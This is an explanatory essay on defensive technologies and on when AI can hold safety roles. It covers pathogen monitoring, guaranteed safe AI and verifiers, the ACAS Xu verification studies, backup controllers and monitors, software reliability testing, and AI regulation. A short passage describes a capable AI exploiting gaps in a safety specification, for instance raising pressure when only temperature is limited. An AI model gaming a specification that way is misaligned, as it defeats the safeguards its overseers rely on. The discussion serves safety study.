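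### A pathogen monitor, from sample to response

The steps between a new virus and a response show how much time an AI tool can save. Suppose a city tests its wastewater every day. Infected people shed traces of the virus into the sewers, sometimes before they see a doctor. Staff take a sample to a laboratory, where a sequencing machine reads the fragments of genetic material in it. Software compares millions of fragments with known organisms and flags any that look new and dangerous. Health workers then look for patients and test them, since a flagged fragment may come from a harmless virus that nobody has catalogued. Officials decide what to do, and finally masks, tests and treatments have to reach people.

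AI helps most with the comparison of fragments. The times in this table are invented to show how the steps add up.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the sample and take it to the laboratory | 2 | 2 |
| Sequence it | 2 | 2 |
| Analyse the fragments and raise an alarm | 4 | 1 |
| Find patients and confirm the virus | 5 | 5 |
| Decide what to do | 7 | 7 |
| Get protection to people | 14 | 14 |
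| Total | 34 | 31 |

AI makes the analysis four times as fast but shortens the whole process by only 9%, from 34 days to 31. Still, if infections double every four days, they grow about 360-fold in 34 days and about 215-fold in 31, so the faster analysis prevents roughly 40% of the infections that would otherwise have occurred by the end of the process. If officials agreed in advance what to do after a confirmed alarm, and so cut their decision from seven days to one, they would save six days, twice as many, without any AI.

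A more sensitive monitor might help more than a faster one. If AI could recognise the virus when half as many people were infected, the alarm would come one doubling earlier, which here means four days. A more sensitive monitor would also raise more false alarms. If 100 cities tested one sample a day and the software wrongly flagged one sample in 1,000, officials would face about 37 false alarms a year. If a real threat appeared once in five years, they would investigate more than 180 false alarms for each real one, and might well stop taking alarms seriously. A large archive of past samples, with the harmless oddities labelled, would reduce the number of false alarms, so Forethought's advice to collect data early could help here.

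Response is harder to speed up. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that disappears within two months. People update their pocket air testers by software, and instructions for a vaccine are due within weeks. The outbreak ends because 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive, in buildings that already filter their air. Even if those people stopped catching and spreading the virus altogether, each infected person would still infect 40% as many others as before, so the outbreak would shrink only if filtering had already brought new infections per case below 2.5. The scenario assumes that somebody spent years installing filters and distributing testers before the virus appeared.

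Safeguards can also go unused after they are invented. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a code lock that the United States began to fit to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. The military resented the locks, was slow to install them for years after they became mandatory, and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt can accept all of this. In their appendices, they recommend early investment in work that AI will be slow to take over, such as experiments limited by the speed of biological processes or tasks that depend on people. Following that advice would mean funding the bottom rows of the table first. A supporter of protective tools might then spend much of a pandemic budget on things that don't use AI, such as air filters, mask stockpiles and agreements about who makes decisions.

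### Tools that serve both sides

Protective tools can also be used in harmful ways. Forethought's paper warns that coordination tools could help a small group take and keep power. A tool that makes promises more credible also makes threats more credible, which could set off a race to extort concessions. Humanity might also use such tools to commit to choices before it is wise enough to make them.

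Nielsen sees a more basic problem, which is that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective. The missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States looks defensive, but many analysts argued that it would make a first strike more tempting by weakening any retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who protects his own side and then releases the disease. Nielsen still regards vaccines as protective on balance. But funders now pay for work they consider protective, and he worries that they could do harm by misjudging it, so he wants independent people to re-examine such judgements regularly.

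Sandberg is more hopeful about judging a tool in advance, at least when it acts directly on the problem and people can measure the result without much dispute. He expects such judgments to be poor for general-purpose technologies, whose effects nobody can predict. By this standard, a pathogen monitor is a good candidate. A forecasting system is a much weaker one, because an aggressor would also want to know what other states are about to do. Researchers have run some experiments in biology and software security on how the balance works out in practice.

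### How many people, and what exists so far

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt estimate that perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk should focus on these tools now, and that this share could easily pass half once the tools are in wide use. They reason that each person could direct a great deal of AI labour, that few people had explored the area, and that many can work in parallel without competing for the same politicians' attention.

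Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't derive the 30% from a calculation, and it is sensitive to what companies will build unaided. Politicians and businesses would pay for better forecasts, and a negotiation tool could be profitable in corporate mergers. Someone who expects firms to build both would concentrate on pathogen monitoring and research on AI safety, and might choose a share nearer 5%. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt could answer that firms may still build the tools a few months too late.

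In practice, supporters have worked on a smaller scale. The investment firm Entrepreneur First opened a defensive acceleration programme before 2025, and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours advertised it to its listeners. Entrepreneur First covered founders' living costs for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in their company, then spent another 12 weeks preparing them to raise money.

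In January 2025 Buterin listed the progress he saw: open-source vaccines, wider recognition of the value of clean indoor air, cheap medical imaging, prediction markets, cryptography for identity documents, and Community Notes, a system that lets users of a social network add corrections to posts. Because the list contains little AI, it is better evidence that people will build protective technology in general than that they can speed up an AI tool enough to have it ready before the danger it is meant for. Two months later, the tools in Forethought's paper were still mostly proposals, described by how they "might help".

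## The case for using AI only where its work can be checked

Some people would accept help from an AI they do not trust, as long as something they do trust checks its work before anyone relies on it. An AI might propose a control program for a chemical plant, for example, and engineers would install it only after verifying that it keeps the plant within safe limits. If this works, it matters much less whether the AI is honest or shares our aims, because a bad proposal fails the check. People could then get some of the help Bostrom expected from a friendly superintelligence without first having to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly.

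### Why checking can be easier than finding

Many problems are easier to check than to solve. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm with one multiplication that they are 83 and 97.

Safety is hard to check because it is a claim about every case. An engineer can show that a controller is unsafe by running it once on a bad input, but to show that it is safe, she has to rule out bad inputs among far more possibilities than she could ever run. Formal verification avoids this problem by using a proof, in which each small step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A computer can check the steps regardless of how the proof was found. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that the checking program can be a few hundred lines long and written by people. Users have to trust that program, but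 they don't need to understand the AI or the proof.

When a system is too complicated to prove safe directly, an AI can search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies that the system is safe. The classic example is a quantity that always falls. If friction keeps draining energy from a ball in a bowl, the ball cannot climb out, so there is no need to trace every path it might take. Finding such a quantity for a power grid run by a neural network may be very hard, but confirming that it always falls is much easier.

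Some claims cannot be checked quickly. An AI's claim that a drug it designed does no harm over 20 years, for example, may be fully testable only by waiting 20 years. Limiting AI to work that can be checked therefore suits some dangerous technologies better than others.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of methods that build on this principle. Their 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Each method has three parts, which a tank in a chemical plant can illustrate:

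- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect their surroundings. For the tank, it would contain equations for how fast the contents heat up and cool down.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable. Here it could be that the temperature never reaches 150°C, the point at which the reaction runs out of control.
- **A verifier** produces a guarantee, which others can audit, that the AI's output meets the specification in the world model.

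Each part can be more or less rigorous. The world model might be a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, or a set of cause-and-effect equations that experts have fully audited. The specification might be a sentence in English or a formula. Ordinary tests rank near the bottom of the paper's scale for verifiers. A sound upper limit on the probability of failure ranks near the top, as does a full proof that this probability is zero within the model. Only the top three of the scale's eleven levels count as a strong guarantee. Engineers can mix levels in one system, for instance by modelling a sensor strictly and the people around it loosely.

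The guarantee has to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and a step lasts one second, the guaranteed probability of safety is at least 99.6% for an hour, about 92% for a day, and almost zero for a year. These figures are lower bounds, and the tank may be much safer. A guarantee is therefore easier to get for a short plan, with a new proof before each further step.

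### What people proved about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and an early neural-network version of it has become a standard test case for proving properties of learned controllers. When another aircraft comes near, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers first computed the best advisory for each situation and stored the results in a lookup table. The table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified aircraft computers, so they trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes. But a network also gives answers for situations between the table's entries, and testing can't cover all of them.

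*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program for proving that these networks obey given rules. Each network contains 300 units that pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we know which of the two each unit does, a standard method can solve the rest with simple algebra. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The program starts without fixing what any unit does and looks for an input that breaks the rule. It repairs units with inconsistent values as it goes, and splits the problem into two cases only when repairs to the same unit keep failing. After it had split on about a tenth of the units, the limits it had worked out on the units' values often determined what all the others did.

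If the program finds an input that breaks the rule, anyone can confirm it by running the network once. If it shows that no such input exists, the rule holds across the whole range, including for inputs that nobody tested. Katz and colleagues checked ten rules:

| Rule | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
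| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| With an intruder close ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| With a slower intruder close ahead and moving away, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Four rules that each require a particular advisory in one region | 1 each | All proved |
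| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| With a large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the advisory is "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | False |

The 35 failures were acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. The failure in the last row was a real fault, which simulations had also shown and which the developers planned to remove by retraining. The proofs also have a weakness, because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding errors small, but said that this did not fully guarantee the results.

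### Why the aircraft could still collide

Five years later, Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the networks together with the aircraft they steer. They made the system's task easier by assuming that its sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed each advisory at once, and that the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. They started from every situation in which the two aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, then worked backwards second by second to see whether the aircraft could have got there from a safe distance while following the system's advisories. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before feeding them to the networks.

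The search usually found a collision course in less than a minute, and replaying it with the original networks, without rounding, also led to a near-collision. In one case, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft. The system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, about 11 miles away, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into it. In a third, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one seconds before the near-collision, because the measured angle to the intruder had just jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Those angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers.

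Both papers can be right, because Katz and colleagues examined one answer at a time, while Bak and Tran examined a sequence of answers with the aircraft moving in between. For example, the rule about an approaching intruder applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they close the gap in less than a second, and even a strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees in that time. If they are at the same altitude, they will pass dangerously close or collide even though the network's advice satisfies the rule. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

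Testing had also missed much of this. Developers had evaluated the system with 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran many batches of that size under their own assumptions. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near-collisions. When their altitudes were converging, it contained 0.07 on average, so about 13 batches in 14 would have contained none. Such simulations are mainly useful for estimating whether a system lowers the total risk. ACAS Xu could lower it and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

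Bak and Tran did prove safety for a narrower case. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 680 to 820 miles per hour), the version with rounded inputs never gets into a near-collision under their assumptions. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It doesn't extend to the original networks, and they found another failure at slightly lower speeds. But it suggests that changing a design until somebody can check it is a useful way to work. Rounding makes a network behave like a large lookup table again, usually with only a small loss in performance, and a computer can check the entries one by one.

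### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also leave the AI controller unproved and instead prove the safety of a simpler system that takes over when the AI gets close to danger. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check whether the car is still in the conditions its designers modelled. If it is not, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core safety rules.

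Suppose an AI controls the heating of the chemical tank and tries to get as much product from it as possible. The backup only turns off the heat and opens the cooling water. In this invented example, the limit is 150°C, the AI can raise the temperature by at most 2°C a minute, a monitor reads the temperature once a minute, and the tank can warm by up to 5°C more after the cooling starts. The monitor must then hand control to the backup at 143°C. If the last reading was just below that, the tank can reach almost 145°C by the next one and almost 150°C before it cools. Nothing the AI does with the heating can push the tank past the limit, so nobody has to prove anything about the AI.

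The proof now depends on a few facts about the tank that engineers can measure. They have to keep measuring them, because if deposits in the cooling pipes let the tank warm by 12°C instead of 5°C, it could reach almost 157°C. The arrangement also means the plant can never run at 147°C, even if the reaction works best at that temperature.

A backup needs a safe state to bring the system to, and some technologies don't have one. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, as Three Mile Island showed, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. In the ACAS Xu case with the slow aircraft, a backup that took over when the intruder came into range might have done no better than the network.

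### Objections to relying on proofs

The most common objection is that a proof covers only a model of the system. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail, but the proof did not cover parachutes, dust or defective transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would raise the success rate from about 50% to about 60%. Attackers have also broken into some verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

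In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because its supporters then have to convince everyone that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least puts them in writing. Nora Ammann, one of their co-authors, adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model puts a temperature below 50 degrees, it is right whether the true value is 20 or 49, and a proof that holds for every value below 50 also holds for the true one.

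Checking an assumption instead of the AI system helps when the assumption is easier to test. An engineer can measure in an afternoon how quickly a tank cools, but nobody could test every decision an AI might make about heating it. For a new virus in a human body, the assumptions are as hard to test as the original question.

In the discussion below Ammann's reply, one critic wrote that monitors and backups would be pointless if people really believed the guarantee. Another reader thought the word "guarantee" was misleading for what is really one safeguard among several. That criticism of the name seems fair, but the monitors still make sense because they are there to detect when the world has stopped matching the model.

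The specification can also be wrong. If a programmer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes the check. Similarly, a proof that the valve light at Three Mile Island worked as designed would have been correct, but the operators would still have believed that the valve was closed.

Gaps in a specification matter more with a capable AI, because it searches hard for the best result that the rules allow. If the specification for a tank limits the temperature but not the pressure, the AI may well find that high pressure gives more product. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate when a strong optimiser works under it. They also suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two versions differ. This would probably help, but if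 people come to rely on an AI to notice what a specification leaves out, the AI has a safety role again, and there is no proof that it has found every gap.

### Biology and human behaviour

Dickson thinks that a DNA sequence can't feasibly be proved harmless, because a verifier would need to simulate its effect on a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Google scientists needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of one brain, so a complete map at the same level of detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

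Steve Omohundro, another co-author, answered in the same discussion that nobody had to predict what a sequence does. A biosafety board would list the sequences it considers safe, and a gatekeeper inside the DNA synthesis machine would refuse all others. Designers could feasibly specify and prove that the machine makes only what is on the list, though they would also have to prevent tampering with it.

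The answer works, but it relies on the board to judge which sequences are safe. If the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it, with a proof that it followed the rules. Much of biological research also consists of making new sequences, which would have to wait for approval. Laboratories could accept the delay for routine orders, but probably not for vaccine research during an outbreak.

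Human behaviour raises a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can include everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case. For ACAS Xu, this would mean allowing the intruder's pilot to turn in any direction at any time. But as Bak and Tran note, no collision-avoidance system can be safe against a faster aircraft that is trying to hit it. The proof would therefore fail for any system, so somebody has to judge which human behaviour to rule out.

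Checking an AI's work is harder when the danger is its effect on people, as with a chatbot that gives harmful advice, because the harm depends on who reads the advice and what they do next. One participant in the discussion asked Ammann how anyone could write a cautious but useful model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. The approach is much more convincing for tanks, firewalls and DNA machines than for systems that work mainly by talking to people.

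### AI-written proofs and ARIA's programme

For decades the most practical objection to verifying software was the work it took. In a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components, including a small operating-system core named seL4, withstood expert attackers' attempts to break into real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. But the effort needed for a proof grew steeply with the size of the program, and few people could do it.

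AI systems may change this, because proofs are unusually well suited to training them. A model proposes a proof, the checker accepts or rejects it, and the accepted proofs become new training material. A program can pass its tests by handling only the tested cases, but a proof has to cover every case.

Results so far are strongest in pure mathematics. In November 2025, Thomas Hubert and colleagues reported in *Nature* a system that does formal mathematical reasoning at the level of school olympiads. Earlier that year, DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, to break a theorem into smaller goals. These problems come with a precise statement to prove, whereas in safety work someone has to write that statement first. The results therefore make verification look much more tractable, but they don't show that AI can write a good world model or specification.

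The largest test of the idea in safety work may be *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it in 2024, and Ammann now directs it. Dalrymple originally planned to develop AI systems that could use the programme's verification tools, demonstrate them on physical systems such as power grids, and build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a gatekeeper.

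The plan changed because AI improved faster than Dalrymple expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had cancelled the work on specialised AI shortly before applications closed because he now expected general models to acquire many of the same abilities anyway. The agency moved the £18 million for that work to the tools themselves. It also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications, though existing projects continue, including one on the supply of medicines. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

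The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them. In 2025, Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use.

ARIA says it made the change because of urgency, and Dalrymple adds that results come faster in software. The critics' objections are also weakest for software, because a program is already a formal object and its world model can be fairly small. A verified firewall would be strong evidence that AI can make proofs practical, but it would show little about whether anyone can model a chemical plant or a reactor well enough.

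Ammann expects to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The approach assumes that AI can help greatly without people having to trust it blindly, but she notes that how much it helps still depends on how reliable and well-behaved the models are. The programme ends in 2027, and she has not decided whether it will hold another funding round for applications before then.

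## The case against giving AI a safety role yet

People can use an AI without having to trust it if they have a proof or a simple backup. Where neither is available, many safety engineers would keep AI out of safety roles until there is evidence that the particular system is reliable in the particular use. They would want to know, for example, how often one version of a model fails to recognise a stuck valve in one type of reactor. They give little weight to what the same model can do elsewhere, however impressive.

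Engineers made the same demand of ordinary software decades ago and found that the stricter a safety requirement is, the longer it takes to check whether a system meets it.

### Evidence about one system in one use

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that puzzles and other generic tests of an AI model cannot show how a system built on it will perform in a particular use, such as intelligence gathering. The paper draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators approve each aircraft design against the requirements for its type and do not certify vehicles in general.

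A model that answers 99% of the questions in an engineering exam correctly may beat most engineers, but it still gets one in 100 wrong. An emergency shutdown system may have to work on all but one in 10,000 occasions, and nobody selects those occasions the way an examiner selects questions.

Engineers in many industries state reliability requirements as safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safeguard may fail when needed. The strictest, level 4, allows fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands.

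### How many clean trials it takes

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, and two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, worked out how much testing such requirements involve. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time it has to act. The chance that it gets through *n* independent uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5% for some value of *p*, a clean record is good evidence that the true value is lower. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

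p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* uses without failure, then, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. This table applies the rule to the safety integrity levels that Khlaaf and Myers West list.

| Safety integrity level | Failures must be rarer than | Clean trials that show it | Time at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 30 | 1 month |
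| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 months |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years |

If the system fails once during the level 4 trials, the total number of trials needed to support the same claim rises to about 47,000, provided that nobody changes the system in the meantime.

Equipment that works continuously, such as flight controls, usually has a limit on failures per hour. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the most frequently quoted limit is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, for civil airliners. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without failure, or some 340,000 years. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

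Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but the wait can still be impractically long. Butler and Finelli considered a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Cost rarely allows testing more than ten copies of such systems.

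Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different method. They considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing. That observer should give the program an even chance of running for the same time again before its first failure. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next ten hours is about 1%.

Testing finds the frequent faults first, so finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, increasing the total testing time almost 12-fold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, raised the average time between failures less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

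### Why AI makes the evidence harder to collect

Both papers are about programs that people wrote, and systems that learn from data make the problem worse. The 3/n rule holds only if the trials resemble real use, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers cannot test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in a paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), called this the main challenge with machine learning, since developers have to guarantee that a system trained on a sample of data will perform adequately on data it has never seen.

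Suppose a system passes 30,000 trials, but 1% of real emergencies are of a kind the trials left out, and it fails in half of those. Its real failure rate is then at least one in 200, which is 50 times worse than the trials seemed to show. Serious accidents often involve situations that nobody thought to test, like the combination of a stuck valve and misleading readings at Three Mile Island.

Updating a model also restarts the count of failure-free trials. Littlewood and Strigini argued that a bad bug fix can make a program worse by any amount, so the only way they saw to gain confidence in the repaired program was to run it for a long time without a failure. A fix to ordinary software may change a few lines, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour anywhere. If a developer replaces a model every six months and testers run one trial a day, each version gets about 180 trials.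 Even if a version passes them all, that shows only that it fails less than once in 60 demands. The operator could keep the old version instead, but it would fall behind in fields where the threats change.

When engineers can't run enough trials, they normally rely on understanding the design. A bridge that stands under twice its heaviest expected load will almost certainly stand under half of it. Software has no equivalent of load, since it fails on particular combinations of inputs, as ACAS Xu did when one angle changed sign. Engineers can still read an ordinary program, isolate the critical parts and check each against a written requirement. In a neural network, there is usually no part that corresponds to a requirement. EASA (2026) wrote that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and the learning process that produced it. A language model can give reasons for its answer,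 but those reasons are also output from the model and may not describe how it reached the answer.

### How promised benefits can loosen the limits

The engineers' case also depends on who decides how safe is safe enough. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risk and leave that decision to the public's institutions. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, arguing that people already accept a similar risk in everyday life.

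According to Khlaaf and Myers West, nobody has gone through this process for AI, and AI companies and some AI safety organisations have set their own limits instead. These groups usually justify their limits by arguing that AI will keep the United States ahead of China or prevent something much worse than the failures it causes. With benefits that large, almost any failure rate looks tolerable. The 97% limit in Bostrom's simplest model of timing shows how far such reasoning can go, though he did not propose it as a standard for approving machines.

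Khlaaf and Myers West call the change in vocabulary that accompanies this argument "safety revisionism". In engineering, society sets a limit and the safety case shows that a system meets it. They read Google DeepMind's framework for advanced AI as using the safety case to help set the limit. Red-teaming traditionally means staging an attack to test how well an organisation would detect and respond to a real one. AI developers use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting its safeguards. Officials who hear these terms may therefore assume that an AI system has passed the traditional tests.

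Khlaaf and Myers West take their examples from the military. The US Defense Department created Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for defence, and its work ended with the creation of a new unit for rapid experimentation. They also cite press reports that the Israeli military used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when choosing targets in Gaza, although the models are known to be weak in Arabic. They expect low military standards to spread, because civilian and military engineers borrow standards from each other.

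These examples are good evidence that armed forces have used AI without the testing safety engineers expect. They are weaker evidence that anyone has relaxed an established numerical limit because of AI's promised benefits, since none involves a regulator changing a number. Khlaaf and Myers West also claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. Newer models have made this much harder to defend, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because even a model that handles most new situations well could fail too often for a shutdown system, and somebody would have to measure how often it fails.

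### Prior knowledge and simulation

Engineers know who built a system, by what method, and how similar systems have performed, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that this knowledge helps only a little. An engineer who can test a program for only 1,000 hours can conclude that it has an even chance of running a million hours without failing only if she essentially believed that before the test. A good record for the developer's method gives only modest support. Even after ten successes in ten attempts, the next product has about a 1 in 12 chance of failing.

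Prior knowledge is strongest when engineers make a small change to a simple, proven design. It is weak for a new AI model, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two models are in the respects that matter for safety.

Regulators have nevertheless approved software that they could not fully verify. Civil aviation began to depend on digital flight controls with the Airbus A320, a step that *Design for Validation* called premature. The paper quotes an official of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the aircraft, admitting that the authority could not fully verify its software. Supporters of AI can fairly ask why a new system should have to pass a test that airliners never passed. Littlewood and Strigini would answer that the airliners' certification was not good enough either. But airliner software at least came with written requirements that engineers could compare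 with the code, so the precedent only partly supports AI.

Simulation is a better reply, at least for equipment that rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that must fail less than once in a billion ten-hour missions, if each test lasted a tenth of a second. Testing would take over a million years for a flight control system that receives ten inputs a second, but about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day. Testing would be faster still for a reactor's shutdown system with a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands. If a simulated emergency takes one minute, a single computer can run 30,000 of them in three weeks.

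Even when an AI can be tested in a simulator, someone has to determine whether each answer was correct, which can take longer than producing it. The simulator also has to generate unusual emergencies as well as ordinary ones, in realistic proportions, but its engineers can include only the kinds they have thought of. Simulation works best where experts know the physics well and a correct response is easy to recognise, such as shutting a valve when the pressure falls.

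### Fallible humans and the cost of waiting

Some people would accept an AI as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than humans do. Littlewood and Strigini raise this possibility for robotic surgery. Surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately reliable robot might lower the risk, and it could operate in situations where a human surgeon cannot.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the standard for judging AI. People could not do the work of many safety-critical systems, so there is no human error rate to compare with AI's. AI also fails differently and less predictably than people, so the same number of errors may not cause the same harm.

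Comparing an AI with humans works for a job that people already do, if their failure rate has been measured under the same conditions. Suppose surgeons cause a certain complication in one operation in 100. If a robot avoids it in 300 operations on similar patients, we can be 95% confident that the robot does no worse. Such a trial is feasible, but it would give little evidence about a rarer and more serious failure that only the robot would cause.

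The comparison also has to cover normal operation. At Three Mile Island, an automatic system that kept the emergency water flowing might have saved the core, but it would also have been connected during the months without an accident, when a false reading could have made it act unnecessarily. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about alarms, whose effect on safety depends on false alarms as well as missed ones, and on the training of the people who hear them.

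Withholding a good tool also does harm. EASA accepts that some AI applications bring a safety benefit that conventional methods could not. Suppose a type of accident kills 100 people a year. A new AI safeguard would cut this to 50 if it works as its developers expect, but would raise it to 300 if it has a serious hidden flaw. On average, using it at once saves lives if the chance of such a flaw is below 20%. These numbers are invented, and in a real case usually nobody knows the chance of a hidden flaw. The harm from waiting is therefore at least as much a reason to find out sooner as to skip the tests.

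For frequent tasks, operators can gather evidence about an AI by running it alongside the existing system and recording what it would have done, without letting it make decisions. A thousand sites that each produced one realistic case a day would collect 30,000 cases in a month. This works for tasks like spotting other aircraft, but it provides little evidence for a reactor's emergency cooling, which may not be needed for years.

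Operators can also rely less on the AI. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the whole plant so that no software has to be extremely reliable. They cite guidance for Britain's nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, however good it seems. Separate safeguards must then provide any further reliability the plant needs. An AI's safety role in such a plant would be small enough to fit the available evidence, as long as the other safeguards don't share its weaknesses.

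### What the rules require in 2026

Most rules for software in safety roles already avoid relying on failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. The aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical target for errors because its writers did not trust the methods for estimating them. It asks for good practice and documentation instead. By contrast, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety (safety that depends on equipment acting correctly), highly recommends statistical testing at level 4 but acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

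Functional-safety standards were not written for learned models, and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. A later technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can apply existing safety standards to the first class and, with extra measures, to the second, but they have no adequate methods yet for the third. The report is guidance, so companies don't have to follow it.

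In 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to consider how serious a failure of the AI would be and how much autonomy it has, and to build on established nuclear engineering practice. The paper sets out shared principles and creates no new legal duties.

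The European Union's AI Act does create duties for AI used in something close to a safety role. As passed in 2024, it treats a component as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. Many AI systems used this way count as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The Act does not set a maximum failure rate, so it leaves Starr's question open.

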